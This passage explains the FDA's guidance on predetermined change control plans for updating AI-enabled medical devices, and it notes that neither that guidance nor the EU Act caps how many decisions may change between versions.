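The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. It published final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit such a plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

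The guidance calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing updates. The device must keep its intended use. The guidance covers both automatic updates and updates that staff install, and it allows versions to differ between hospitals.

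The FDA guidance isn't binding and sets no general limit on drift. The manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria for its own device, and the FDA reviews them. For example, a plan for tumour-detection software might require every new version to detect at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Two versions could both meet that standard while missing different tumours. Limiting this would require a separate cap on how many decisions change between versions, and neither the EU Act nor the FDA guidance sets one.
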